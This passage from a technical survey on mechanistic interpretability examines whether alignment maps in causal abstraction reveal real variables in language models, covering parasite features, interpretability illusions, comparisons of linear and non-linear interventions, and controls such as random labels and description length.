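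Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. This supports their claim that some maps have predictive value, but it doesn't show whether non-linear maps can have it too. The reversible network's result suggests they can, since it predicted the trained Pythia model's responses for names it wasn't trained on. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to depend on the kind of system and the task, and they don't insist on linear ones.

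They also argue that the theorem matters less in practice because even reversible networks with several layers could not learn the required maps. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but reversible networks learned very accurate maps for the other algorithms in the equality task and for the untrained Pythia models.

Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose taking the restriction from linguistics instead. They would allow only maps to subspaces that fit known rules of a language, then switch off a rule and test what happens. For example, one rule changes "n" to "ng" before "g", so switching off its feature should make the model produce the form with a plain "n". Such rules give researchers independent reasons to test one algorithm rather than another. But the theorem also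 covers linguistically plausible algorithms, so a better hypothesis helps only if the map is also too simple to supply the predicted answers itself.

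## Does restricting the map to linear functions prevent false findings?

The proof for unrestricted maps requires a map that can assign a separate result to every swap, which a linear map can't do. But a linear map can still combine two directions that the network doesn't connect, so that a difference along one changes the output through the other. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (*Parasite Features*, 2026) call this combination a parasite feature.

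### A neuron that does nothing

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The key next to the counter is" and "The keys next to the counter are". A direction in one of its layers controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron to that layer with the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model has the same output as the old one on every input.

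A researcher then tests an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. We can write each activation as two numbers, the gender neuron's value and the position along the number direction. In this example, the model chooses a plural verb when the second value is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is".

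Suppose the researcher swaps the projection onto the direction halfway between the two axes. The activations differ by (2, 0), and the projection of this difference onto the halfway direction is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's activation gives (0, 0.5), so the model now continues with "are". Swapping the man's value into the woman's activation gives (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". Both results match the algorithm's predictions even though nothing in the model reads the gender neuron, because the swap turned a difference in gender into a movement along the number direction.

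Testing on ordinary inputs would reveal this mistake, because the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is" and the algorithm predicts "are", but such tests can't reveal a false algorithm that always gives the right answer.

### Reading one direction and writing another

Every linear swap of a single coordinate can be written as

h_new = h_base + ( r · (h_source − h_base) ) w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. With a rotation, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps allow them to differ, as long as r · w = 1.

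This determines how far a swap can move an activation. If two activations agree along the number direction, swapping through a rotation can move the base along that direction by at most half the distance between them. In the example, the activations were 2 apart and the base moved by 1. If singular subjects had been at −3 instead of −0.5, no rotation could have produced a plural verb. A linear map that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 2) still could have, because it turns (−1, −3) into (−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 1).

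Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

1. One direction separates the two classes of input, with a gap between them.
2. Another direction controls the output, so that pushing an activation far enough along it reliably produces one behaviour or the other.
3. Within each class, the activations lie close together along the separating direction. Otherwise a map strong enough to change the output when the classes differ might also change it when they don't.

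A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the classes, so that difference has to be large compared with the activations' positions along the controlling direction.

### Gender, addition and sentiment in real models

To look for parasite features in trained models, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation and then applies a linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates, which adds three adjustable numbers in their implementation. They then swapped one coordinate.

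The first test of the absurd gender rule used Pythia-1B, with 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs. The flexible map had a strong effect in many layers and worked better than a rotation. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, at about 13 compared with 12 for the flexible map. So even a rotation can make a subject's gender determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

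The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of the problems. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so a one carries to the tens. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had included this carry as a plausible variable in the model, but researchers couldn't find it with rotations. They could with the flexible map, which worked best in layer 20. Unlike the gender rule, the carry algorithm also gives the right answer on ordinary inputs, so a researcher might well have reported that the model stores the carry in that layer.

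To check this, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over the plane of the two transformed coordinates and plotted how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other changed the answer by +10 or −10. In the same plot for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

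Next, they removed the plane from the activation. The model still solved 98.8% of the problems, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. If the model depended on this plane to carry, it should have failed many problems. But other parts of the model might have compensated, so the researchers call this strong evidence but not proof.

Finally, they trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one never adds 7 to a sum, so the map must have created that link. The original swap's success is therefore poor evidence that the model uses this direction to carry. The model may still store a carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

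In a third task, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and then named the sentiment. The map made the topic (food or entertainment) control the answer. Even on test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were absent from training, swapping the topic made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. Testing on new words therefore didn't expose the false finding, as testing on new names did in the indirect-object experiments, presumably because the direction that separates food from entertainment also works for new nouns.

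### When are two directions unrelated?

Calling a feature a parasite assumes that the network doesn't connect the two directions when it runs normally. Sutter and colleagues don't formally define this independence, but they give two conditions they believe are generally sufficient, though not necessary. The first is that the directions track unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should process separately. The second is that the directions don't interact inside the network, meaning moving along the separating direction doesn't change how far one must move along the controlling direction to change the output.

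The first condition clearly holds for the gender rule. It doesn't hold for addition, because a carry should add ten to the answer. For addition, the case for a parasite depends on the layout of the plane, the removal experiment and the maps for other amounts. Together, these are fairly convincing, but none of them shows how the model computes the carry.

### An earlier illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a special case of this problem. They combine two perpendicular directions of length 1:

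v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The two prompts' activations differ along the disconnected direction, which has no effect on later layers. They have the same value along the dormant direction, but moving the activation along it would change the output. Patching along v adds half the difference along the disconnected direction to the component along the dormant one.

Such pairs should be common inside MLP layers. An MLP's hidden activation has many more dimensions than its output, so the second weight matrix maps many directions to zero. On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to store the order of the two names, although that layer contributes very little to the known circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it. They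 argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

They also connect the illusion to fact editing. Patching one direction has nearly the same effect as a simple edit to the layer's weights, so an edit can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by removing the part of v that the next matrix ignores and patching along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they consider the direction illusory.

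### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a direction everyone accepts. They use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which outputs its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The table shows what happens when patching from the input 5 into the input 1, which should change the output from 1 to 5.

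| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit, without the ignored part | (1, 0.32, 1.16) | 1.8 |
| The same, rescaled to length 1 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |

Both sides accept the third unit as genuine, and Makelov and colleagues consider the halfway direction illusory. But without the ignored part, patching the third unit raises the output by 0.8 instead of 4. The test rejects this genuine direction because only 20% of the effect remains.

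The last row weakens this objection. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the shortened direction to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling restores the whole effect, so the third unit passes. The halfway direction passes too, because both directions become the same vector once shortened and rescaled. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the rescaled test works in a real MLP layer, whose output has many numbers.

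The two sides mostly agree on what happens in the network, and both expect such directions to be common in MLP layers. They disagree about whether a successful patch has found a representation. Makelov and colleagues think it has only if the network uses the patched direction without intervention. In their view, a patch that activates a dormant pathway creates a variable instead of locating one. Wu and colleagues reply that activations vary in many directions across inputs, and that this variation need not avoid directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They therefore think the patch reveals how the network spreads information over its neurons.

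Makelov and colleagues consider an interpretation that would support this view. The layer might contain two real representations of the same variable whose effects normally cancel, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. They think this is possible but implausible, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The directions found in its MLP layers had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, although the model solves 91.6% of the prompts. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the names, which can shrink a lot before the answer changes. A researcher who checked IIA would probably have rejected these directions, but the same check doesn't help with the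 addition task, where the swaps usually worked.

Wu and colleagues' main objection also doesn't apply to parasite features, because the separating direction can be one that later layers use. The direction for food and entertainment may well help the model predict other words. The controlling direction can also be active in ordinary use, so a patched activation may resemble one the model produces on other inputs. The finding should be rejected because the map supplied the link between the directions. The gender neuron is the clearest example, since deleting it would leave every output unchanged.

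### Decodable quantities that the output doesn't use

A parasite needs a direction that separates the inputs, and networks can have such directions even for quantities they don't use. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in another base B. The prompt also gives the digit's position D, counted from 0 on the right. The obvious method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For position 1 of 255 in base 16, 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15.

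The models answered 99.83% of test prompts correctly, and linear probes could read the intermediate quantities at the token that holds D. The R² was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N divided by B^D, both before and after rounding. Predicting them directly from N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. However, the probes could read some of these quantities nearly as well before training, so their accuracy doesn't establish that the models follow the obvious method.

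Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from this token. They replaced the keys and values that these positions receive from it with those from another prompt, at every layer:

| What differs in the other prompt | Original answer | Other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions read N divided by B^D from this token, changing N or B should have changed the answer, but only changing D did. A separate search for a small circuit also found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly different routes. This circuit kept 28% of the possible connections between positions and still answered 93.4% of prompts correctly.

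Darade and Thorat show only that the output positions don't receive the quotient along the tested route. They don't claim that the models never compute it, because the output positions might do so themselves. They swapped in keys and values taken unchanged from a real run and didn't train an alignment map, so no trained map could have joined unrelated directions. This also means we don't know whether DAS would have found a parasite at this token.

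### Changes of coordinates that keep their meaning

Allowing only linear maps also rules out some harmless non-linear ones. For example, one can describe a point in the plane of the weekday circle with two perpendicular coordinates or, away from the centre, with an angle and a radius. The second description is non-linear, but a researcher who swaps the whole plane gets the same result with either.

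*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out how far this freedom extends. It assumes that the coordinates are already divided into blocks, that each block stands for one concept, and that the resulting causal abstraction is exact. It also assumes that the models are deterministic and that every intervention sets whole blocks to fixed values.

Under these conditions, re-expressing each block in new coordinates with any invertible function, linear or not, preserves every abstraction built on the blocks. So does reordering the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any change that isn't a combination of these two breaks at least one abstraction.

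One counterexample has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each in its own block. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the intervention no longer sets y₁ to a fixed value. The same thing happens with ordinary numbers under the linear map y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₂, because setting x₁ to 0 again makes y₁ equal to y₂. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore doesn't guarantee that each block keeps its meaning, but keeping the map within blocks does, even if it is non-linear.

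The theorem gives no guarantee when a change mixes blocks but still preserves a particular abstraction. For instance, if a concept depends only on whether two bits are equal, flipping both bits according to a bit from another block leaves the concept unchanged.

Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between small autoencoders trained on artificial data. They trained ten models to receive the interventions and kept the four that reconstructed the data well. The transferred interventions had a normalised error of at most 0.012. This was an easy test because the autoencoders' design matched how the researchers generated the data. The theorem also takes the original abstraction as given, so it doesn't help a researcher decide whether the network uses the blocks that way.

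### What the restriction buys

A linear map can use only directions that already exist in the activations, and it must handle every swap the same way. This rules out the lookup table in the any-algorithm proof, and it is probably why the two rival algorithms could be distinguished only with the simple maps in the earlier experiment.

How much protection remains depends on which pairs of directions the network contains. Sutter and colleagues found suitable pairs easily and suspect that parasites are common. Rotations are safer than other linear maps because they can't amplify a difference, but they still made gender control verb number in GPT-2 Medium. In Llama, adding three adjustable numbers to a rotation was enough to find a carry that the model probably doesn't use. Researchers who report a "linear" alignment should therefore specify which kind of linear map they used.

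A high IIA with a linear map is good evidence that the activations contain one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, or a single direction that does both. It doesn't show that the network passes information from the first direction to the second when nobody intervenes.

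## How can one test whether a non-linear decomposition has earned its cost?

A high IIA can come from the map instead of the network, so it isn't enough to justify a non-linear map. A non-linear map should at least score higher than a linear one on the same task, and researchers have begun to compare the two directly.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods for finding a variable in a language model's activations. A researcher submits a map from activations to new coordinates, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. The benchmark's code swaps those coordinates between prompts and computes IIA. Its RAVEL task uses prompts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". A method has to isolate one attribute, such as the continent, from the city's other attributes.

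Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition built on this benchmark. DAS was the strongest existing method for finding variables, and the only team that entered this part of the competition submitted two extensions of it. One adds a small MLP to the map during training:

h = GELU(W_up x)

x̂ = tanh(W_down h)

The other extension keeps tanh, which maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, but leaves out the MLP. The table shows IIA averaged over layers and prompt sets. The model is Llama-3.1 8B except in the last row.

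| Variable | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | 53% | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| A city's country | 47% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| A city's language | 47% | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| The carry in addition | 35% | 54% | 53% | not submitted |
| Position of the correct answer, multiple choice | 46% | 77% | not submitted | 81% |
| The same, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 49% | 78% | 78% | 81% |

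On the city tasks, both extensions beat DAS by 8 to 12 points. The version without the MLP did just as well as the one with it, however, and the MLP accounts for most of the added complexity. The MLP may have helped a little with multiple-choice questions in Qwen, but the test sets have only 50 questions each, so a difference of three points could easily be noise. There was no gain on the carry, which may be the right result, since Llama probably doesn't use the carry that more flexible linear maps can find.

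These gains are also weak evidence that Llama stores facts about cities non-linearly. The method uses the MLP only during training, so the map that produced the score doesn't contain it. The MLP may just have helped training find better directions, which a linear map trained differently might also find. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the extensions isolate variables the model really has.

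### Curved edits and straight edits

Other researchers have compared the two approaches by moving an activation gradually from one value to another, either along a straight line (a linear edit) or along a curve fitted to the model's ordinary activations (a non-linear edit).

The circle of weekdays shows why this can matter. If the circle has radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre, where the model's activations for single days never lie, while the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Between neighbouring days the two paths hardly differ, because the line's midpoint is still 0.90 from the centre.

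Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives the possible answers. They moved activations from one average to another in 50 steps, by both routes, and added up how far the model's outputs were from the second curve.

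They also ran the experiment in reverse. They started from a path along the curve of ordinary outputs, searched for activations that would make the model produce that path, and measured how closely these activations followed the fitted activation curve. An R² of 1 in the table would be a perfect match.

| Answers | Straying, straight edit | Straying, curved edit | R² with the curve, straight line | R² with the curve, activations found by search |
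|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, curved edits kept the output 2.8 times closer to ordinary outputs than straight edits did. With straight edits, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any single day.

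But the curved and straight routes start and end at the same activations. A researcher who only wants to swap Monday for Thursday gets the same output either way, so the curve is useful only for the steps in between. The activations also come from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, and with so few layers left to change them, it is less surprising that activations and outputs have similar shapes. Finally, the comparison is with one long straight line, but short straight edits from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday would also stay close to the circle, without a spline.

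*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model's predicted numbers should follow a distribution with a fixed spread. Straight-line edits to the mean pushed the predictions far from any such distribution, while edits along a fitted curve kept them closer. However, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that methods that follow a fitted spline need supervision, because someone has to label the activations before averaging them.

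The ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance indicates when a curve might be worth its extra complexity. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which edits a model's persona, reports that the curved and straight routes nearly coincide when the ratio is low, and calls the ratio a reliable sign of when a curve will help.

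*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratio for traits such as power-seeking and found large deviations from 1. But the paper defines the curved distance in the units of the original activations and the straight distance in the units of a compressed version. If the compression halved every length, the ratio would be 2 even on flat data. The ratio can measure curvature only if both distances are on the same scale.

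Raval and colleagues edit activations by first mapping them into a space of polynomial features, where a straight step corresponds to a curved one in the original space. They report that this consistently worked better than linear edits in two small language models. On artificial data from spheres of different sizes, their edits strayed about a third as far from the data as linear ones when the curvature was strongest. But they increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere from a radius of 100 to 0.5 before projecting it into 512 dimensions, and tried the same range of step sizes throughout. A straight step of a given length ends much further from a small sphere than from a large one, so the advantage may partly reflect step size.

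### A linear baseline with the same training

The linear map should have the same training objective, examples, number of swapped coordinates and amount of tuning as the non-linear map it is compared with. Otherwise, a mismatch in any of these could explain the difference in score. The linear map should also be able to use several dimensions, since a plane is enough to swap one weekday for another.

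Raval and colleagues' method makes it easy to compare linear and non-linear editing. With polynomials of degree 1, the method is ordinary linear editing, and a researcher can raise the degree to 2 or 3 while leaving everything else unchanged.

If the linear map does as well, it is the better choice, because the non-linear map adds nothing on this task. Equal performance doesn't show that the network stores the variable linearly, since both maps could be creating the effect. If the non-linear map does better, the network may store the variable non-linearly, or the map may be flexible enough to produce the answers itself. For example, Kim (2026) reports in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* that a non-linear map changed one trained behaviour where a linear map with the same objective barely did. The other tests help distinguish these two explanations.

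### Comparing a part with the whole activation

A trained map can have a larger effect than the network's own activation. Copying the whole activation from the second run requires no training, so its effect depends only on the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose this copying as a reference for every trained swap in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

One experiment tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews that should lead it to output "great" or "terrible". At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation from a run on another input has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. But intervening on a single direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) moved the log odds between the two words three times as far. On CausalGym, a benchmark for locating linguistic features, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation.

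A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation because the rest of the activation can have the opposite effect. Suppose copying the whole activation raises the log odds by 1. Copying only the learned direction might raise them by 3, while copying the remainder lowers them by 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output changes roughly linearly. Under that condition, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect.

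DAS finds such directions because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training rewards an effect larger than the one the network produces. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

Copying the whole activation from the second run is also a valid reference for non-linear maps, because swapping all the coordinates of any invertible map and translating back gives exactly that activation. Suppose copying everything moves the log odds by 1, an intervention through a linear map moves them by 2, and one through a non-linear map moves them by 4. The larger effect doesn't mean that the non-linear map locates the variable more precisely.

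A failure is more serious when copying the whole activation has no detectable effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found places in the network where this was true but DAS still changed the output. Two real effects could be cancelling each other out, but a researcher would need separate evidence of both before claiming that the variable is there.

Copying part of an activation can still be more accurate than copying all of it, for a good reason. On RAVEL, copying the whole activation scored lower than DAS, probably because it changes all of a city's attributes when the task is to change just one. Copying the whole activation is therefore a more useful reference for judging the size of an effect than for judging how well a method isolates a variable.

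### Untrained models

Researchers can also fit the same map to a copy of the model with random weights, which can't contain the algorithm. The map fails this test if it seems to find the algorithm anyway. Sutter and colleagues found that reversible networks fail badly on the indirect-object task.

After such a failure, the score on the trained model is no longer evidence that the model uses the algorithm, although it may still do so. A low score on the untrained model is reassuring only if the map was trained enough, and in the same way, on both models. Even then, the test can miss a map that exploits something the trained model learned for another purpose, as happens with parasite features.

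### Arbitrary labels

A powerful probe can likewise score well on a property such as part of speech because the probe itself has learned the property. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The activations can help the probe identify the word, but the probe has to memorise which label goes with it. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

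A control task for an alignment map needs an arbitrary algorithm as well as arbitrary labels. For example, a researcher could label each city red or blue by coin toss, so that nothing in the model connects the label to the answer. The researcher could then train the map so that swapping in a red city makes the model answer "Europe" and swapping in a blue one makes it answer "Asia".

Suppose a linear map scores 80% on the real variable and 55% on the control, and a non-linear map scores 90% and 85%. The linear map's selectivity is 25 points, while the non-linear map's is only 5. The non-linear map's 90% might come almost entirely from memorised cities, so the linear map's 80% is better evidence about the model.

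The control should test the map on new sentences that contain cities from its training data. The coin toss for any other city is unpredictable, so even a map with unlimited memory would fail on it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the map can't memorise.

Low accuracy on random labels rules out only memorisation. A map that itself compares two objects, when the network should be doing the comparison, could still score low on random labels because it isn't memorising anything. Controls that follow a simple but false rule are better at exposing this, as with the maps that made a carry change a sum by 7 instead of 10.

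### New inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Maps for untrained models failed on new names but not on new sentences, so researchers should keep some names, cities or objects out of training entirely and test on those.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's private test set for indirect object identification can be used to test generalization, because it contains names and objects that appear in none of the public data. But the competing team didn't enter its extensions of DAS for that task, so we don't know whether the extensions' advantage would hold on unseen names and objects.

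A map that works only on familiar names can still change the model's answers for those names, but it doesn't support a claim about a general variable. If the map also works on new names, it has captured some regularity, though the network may not use that regularity for the task, as with the parasite that linked a review's topic to its sentiment.

### A curve of accuracy against complexity

Testing only one linear and one non-linear map leaves out maps of intermediate complexity. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed judging probes by the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative is better on one without being worse on the other.

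The same plot works for alignment maps. In this invented example, a researcher fits four maps to two trained models and an untrained one:

| Map | Model A | Model B | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, swap one coordinate | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Rotation, swap two coordinates | 91% | 56% | 51% |
| Small non-linear map | 92% | 90% | 55% |
| Large non-linear map | 99% | 99% | 98% |

For model A, a plane is enough, and the small non-linear map adds one point. For model B, the small non-linear map adds 34 points, compared with 4 on the untrained model, as we would expect if model B stores the variable along a curve. We can't learn anything about either model from the large map, because it does almost as well on the untrained model.

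All four maps are on the Pareto frontier for both trained models, since each extra step in complexity raises the score. The frontier therefore shows how much the score rises with complexity, but not how much complexity to accept. It can rule out a map only when a simpler one scores at least as well. In the competition, this rules out the extension with the MLP on the city tasks, if one counts its parameters during training.

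The shape of the curve also depends on the measure of complexity, such as parameter count, polynomial degree or the number of random labels the map can memorise. These measures can disagree, since a large network that is hard to train might have many parameters but memorise few labels. If the non-linear map's advantage appears under only one measure, it is weak support for using the map.

### Paying for the map in bits

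Description length measures both accuracy and complexity in bits, so a researcher can add them. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied it to probes in 2020. In their setup, one person sends another the correct labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe makes the labels more predictable, so they take fewer bits to send, but the bits needed to describe the probe also count toward the total.

For alignment maps, the message would contain the network's outputs under a planned list of interventions. Both people already have the network and the inputs. The map and the algorithm predict a probability p for each output, which then takes −log₂ p bits to send:

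total length = bits to describe the map + sum of −log₂ p over all cases

If a linear map gives the correct output a probability of 0.80, encoding that output takes 0.32 bits. If a non-linear map raises the probability to 0.89, encoding takes 0.17 bits, which saves 0.15 bits per case, or 1,500 bits over 10,000 cases. The non-linear map is worth using only if its description is less than 1,500 bits longer than the linear one's. Over 100,000 cases, that limit rises to 15,000 bits.

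If a non-linear map takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a linear one but saves 0.15 bits per case, its total is 3,500 bits longer over 10,000 cases and 10,000 bits shorter over 100,000. If its total is longer, the data don't yet justify the extra complexity, although more data might.

How much complexity this allows depends on the code the sender and receiver agree on. Suppose the non-linear map has 100,000 extra parameters and saves 750,000 bits over 5 million test cases. At 32 bits per parameter, describing the extra parameters takes 3.2 million bits, more than the map saves. At 4 bits per parameter it takes 400,000 bits, so the map is worth its extra complexity, provided that rounding the parameters doesn't hurt its predictions.

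Another code sends no parameters. The sender transmits a first batch of outputs without any map. The sender and receiver then train the same kind of map on that batch, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They repeat this for each later batch, training on all the data sent so far. A complex map lengthens the code by predicting the early batches poorly. The length also depends on the size and order of the batches and on the training procedure.

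The code also determines which functions count as simple. The non-linear description of the weekday circle is very short if the code has a short symbol for "convert to angle and radius", but long if the code has only addition and multiplication, because the description must then approximate the conversion. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of every description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the reduction in length that the non-linear description offers.

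The number of cases is also partly a choice. A thousand inputs give 999,000 ordered pairs to swap, so a researcher who counts every pair can justify a much more complex map from the same text than one who counts each input once. Description length is therefore most convincing when the non-linear map gives a shorter total description under several reasonable codes and the researcher fixed the list of cases beforehand.

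### Predicting an intervention left out of the fitting

A map that describes how a network works should also predict the results of interventions not used to fit it. For example, a researcher could fit the map by swapping one variable, then test it by changing two at once, setting a variable to a value between the training values, or removing it. The researcher has to write down the prediction before running the experiment and leave the map unchanged afterwards.

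Wurgaft and colleagues' curved edits come close to this. They fitted the activation curve to averages from ordinary runs, so training couldn't adjust it to produce the outputs they wanted. In the same way, they fitted a two-dimensional sheet to the model's activations as it read random walks over a 5 × 5 grid whose positions were arbitrary words. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the horizontal position and mostly left the vertical one unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Straight edits jumped between positions. DAS and reversible networks provide weaker evidence when the test uses the same kind of swap as the training, because they were trained to make that swap work.

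This test can favour a non-linear decomposition only if the linear and non-linear accounts predict different results. The weekday circle is one such case. In Llama, the angle seems to store the day and the radius the model's certainty about it. Suppose a researcher fits an angle-and-radius map only to prompts that make the day clear, then applies it to a prompt in which a flight may or may not leave on Monday. Changing the angle to Wednesday while keeping the radius should make Wednesday the model's top answer but leave its uncertainty unchanged. Copying both the angle and the radius from a prompt where the day is clearly Wednesday should also make the model confident. To check this, the researcher needs the model's probabilities, since its top answer could be Wednesday in both cases.

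If the model's output becomes certain in both cases, the radius doesn't control certainty at that layer, and a linear swap of the plane loses nothing. The plane that supposedly held the carry in Llama failed a test of this kind, because removing it left the model's addition almost intact. After such a failure, a researcher can still report that the trained swap changes the output, but not that the map describes how the model normally computes it.
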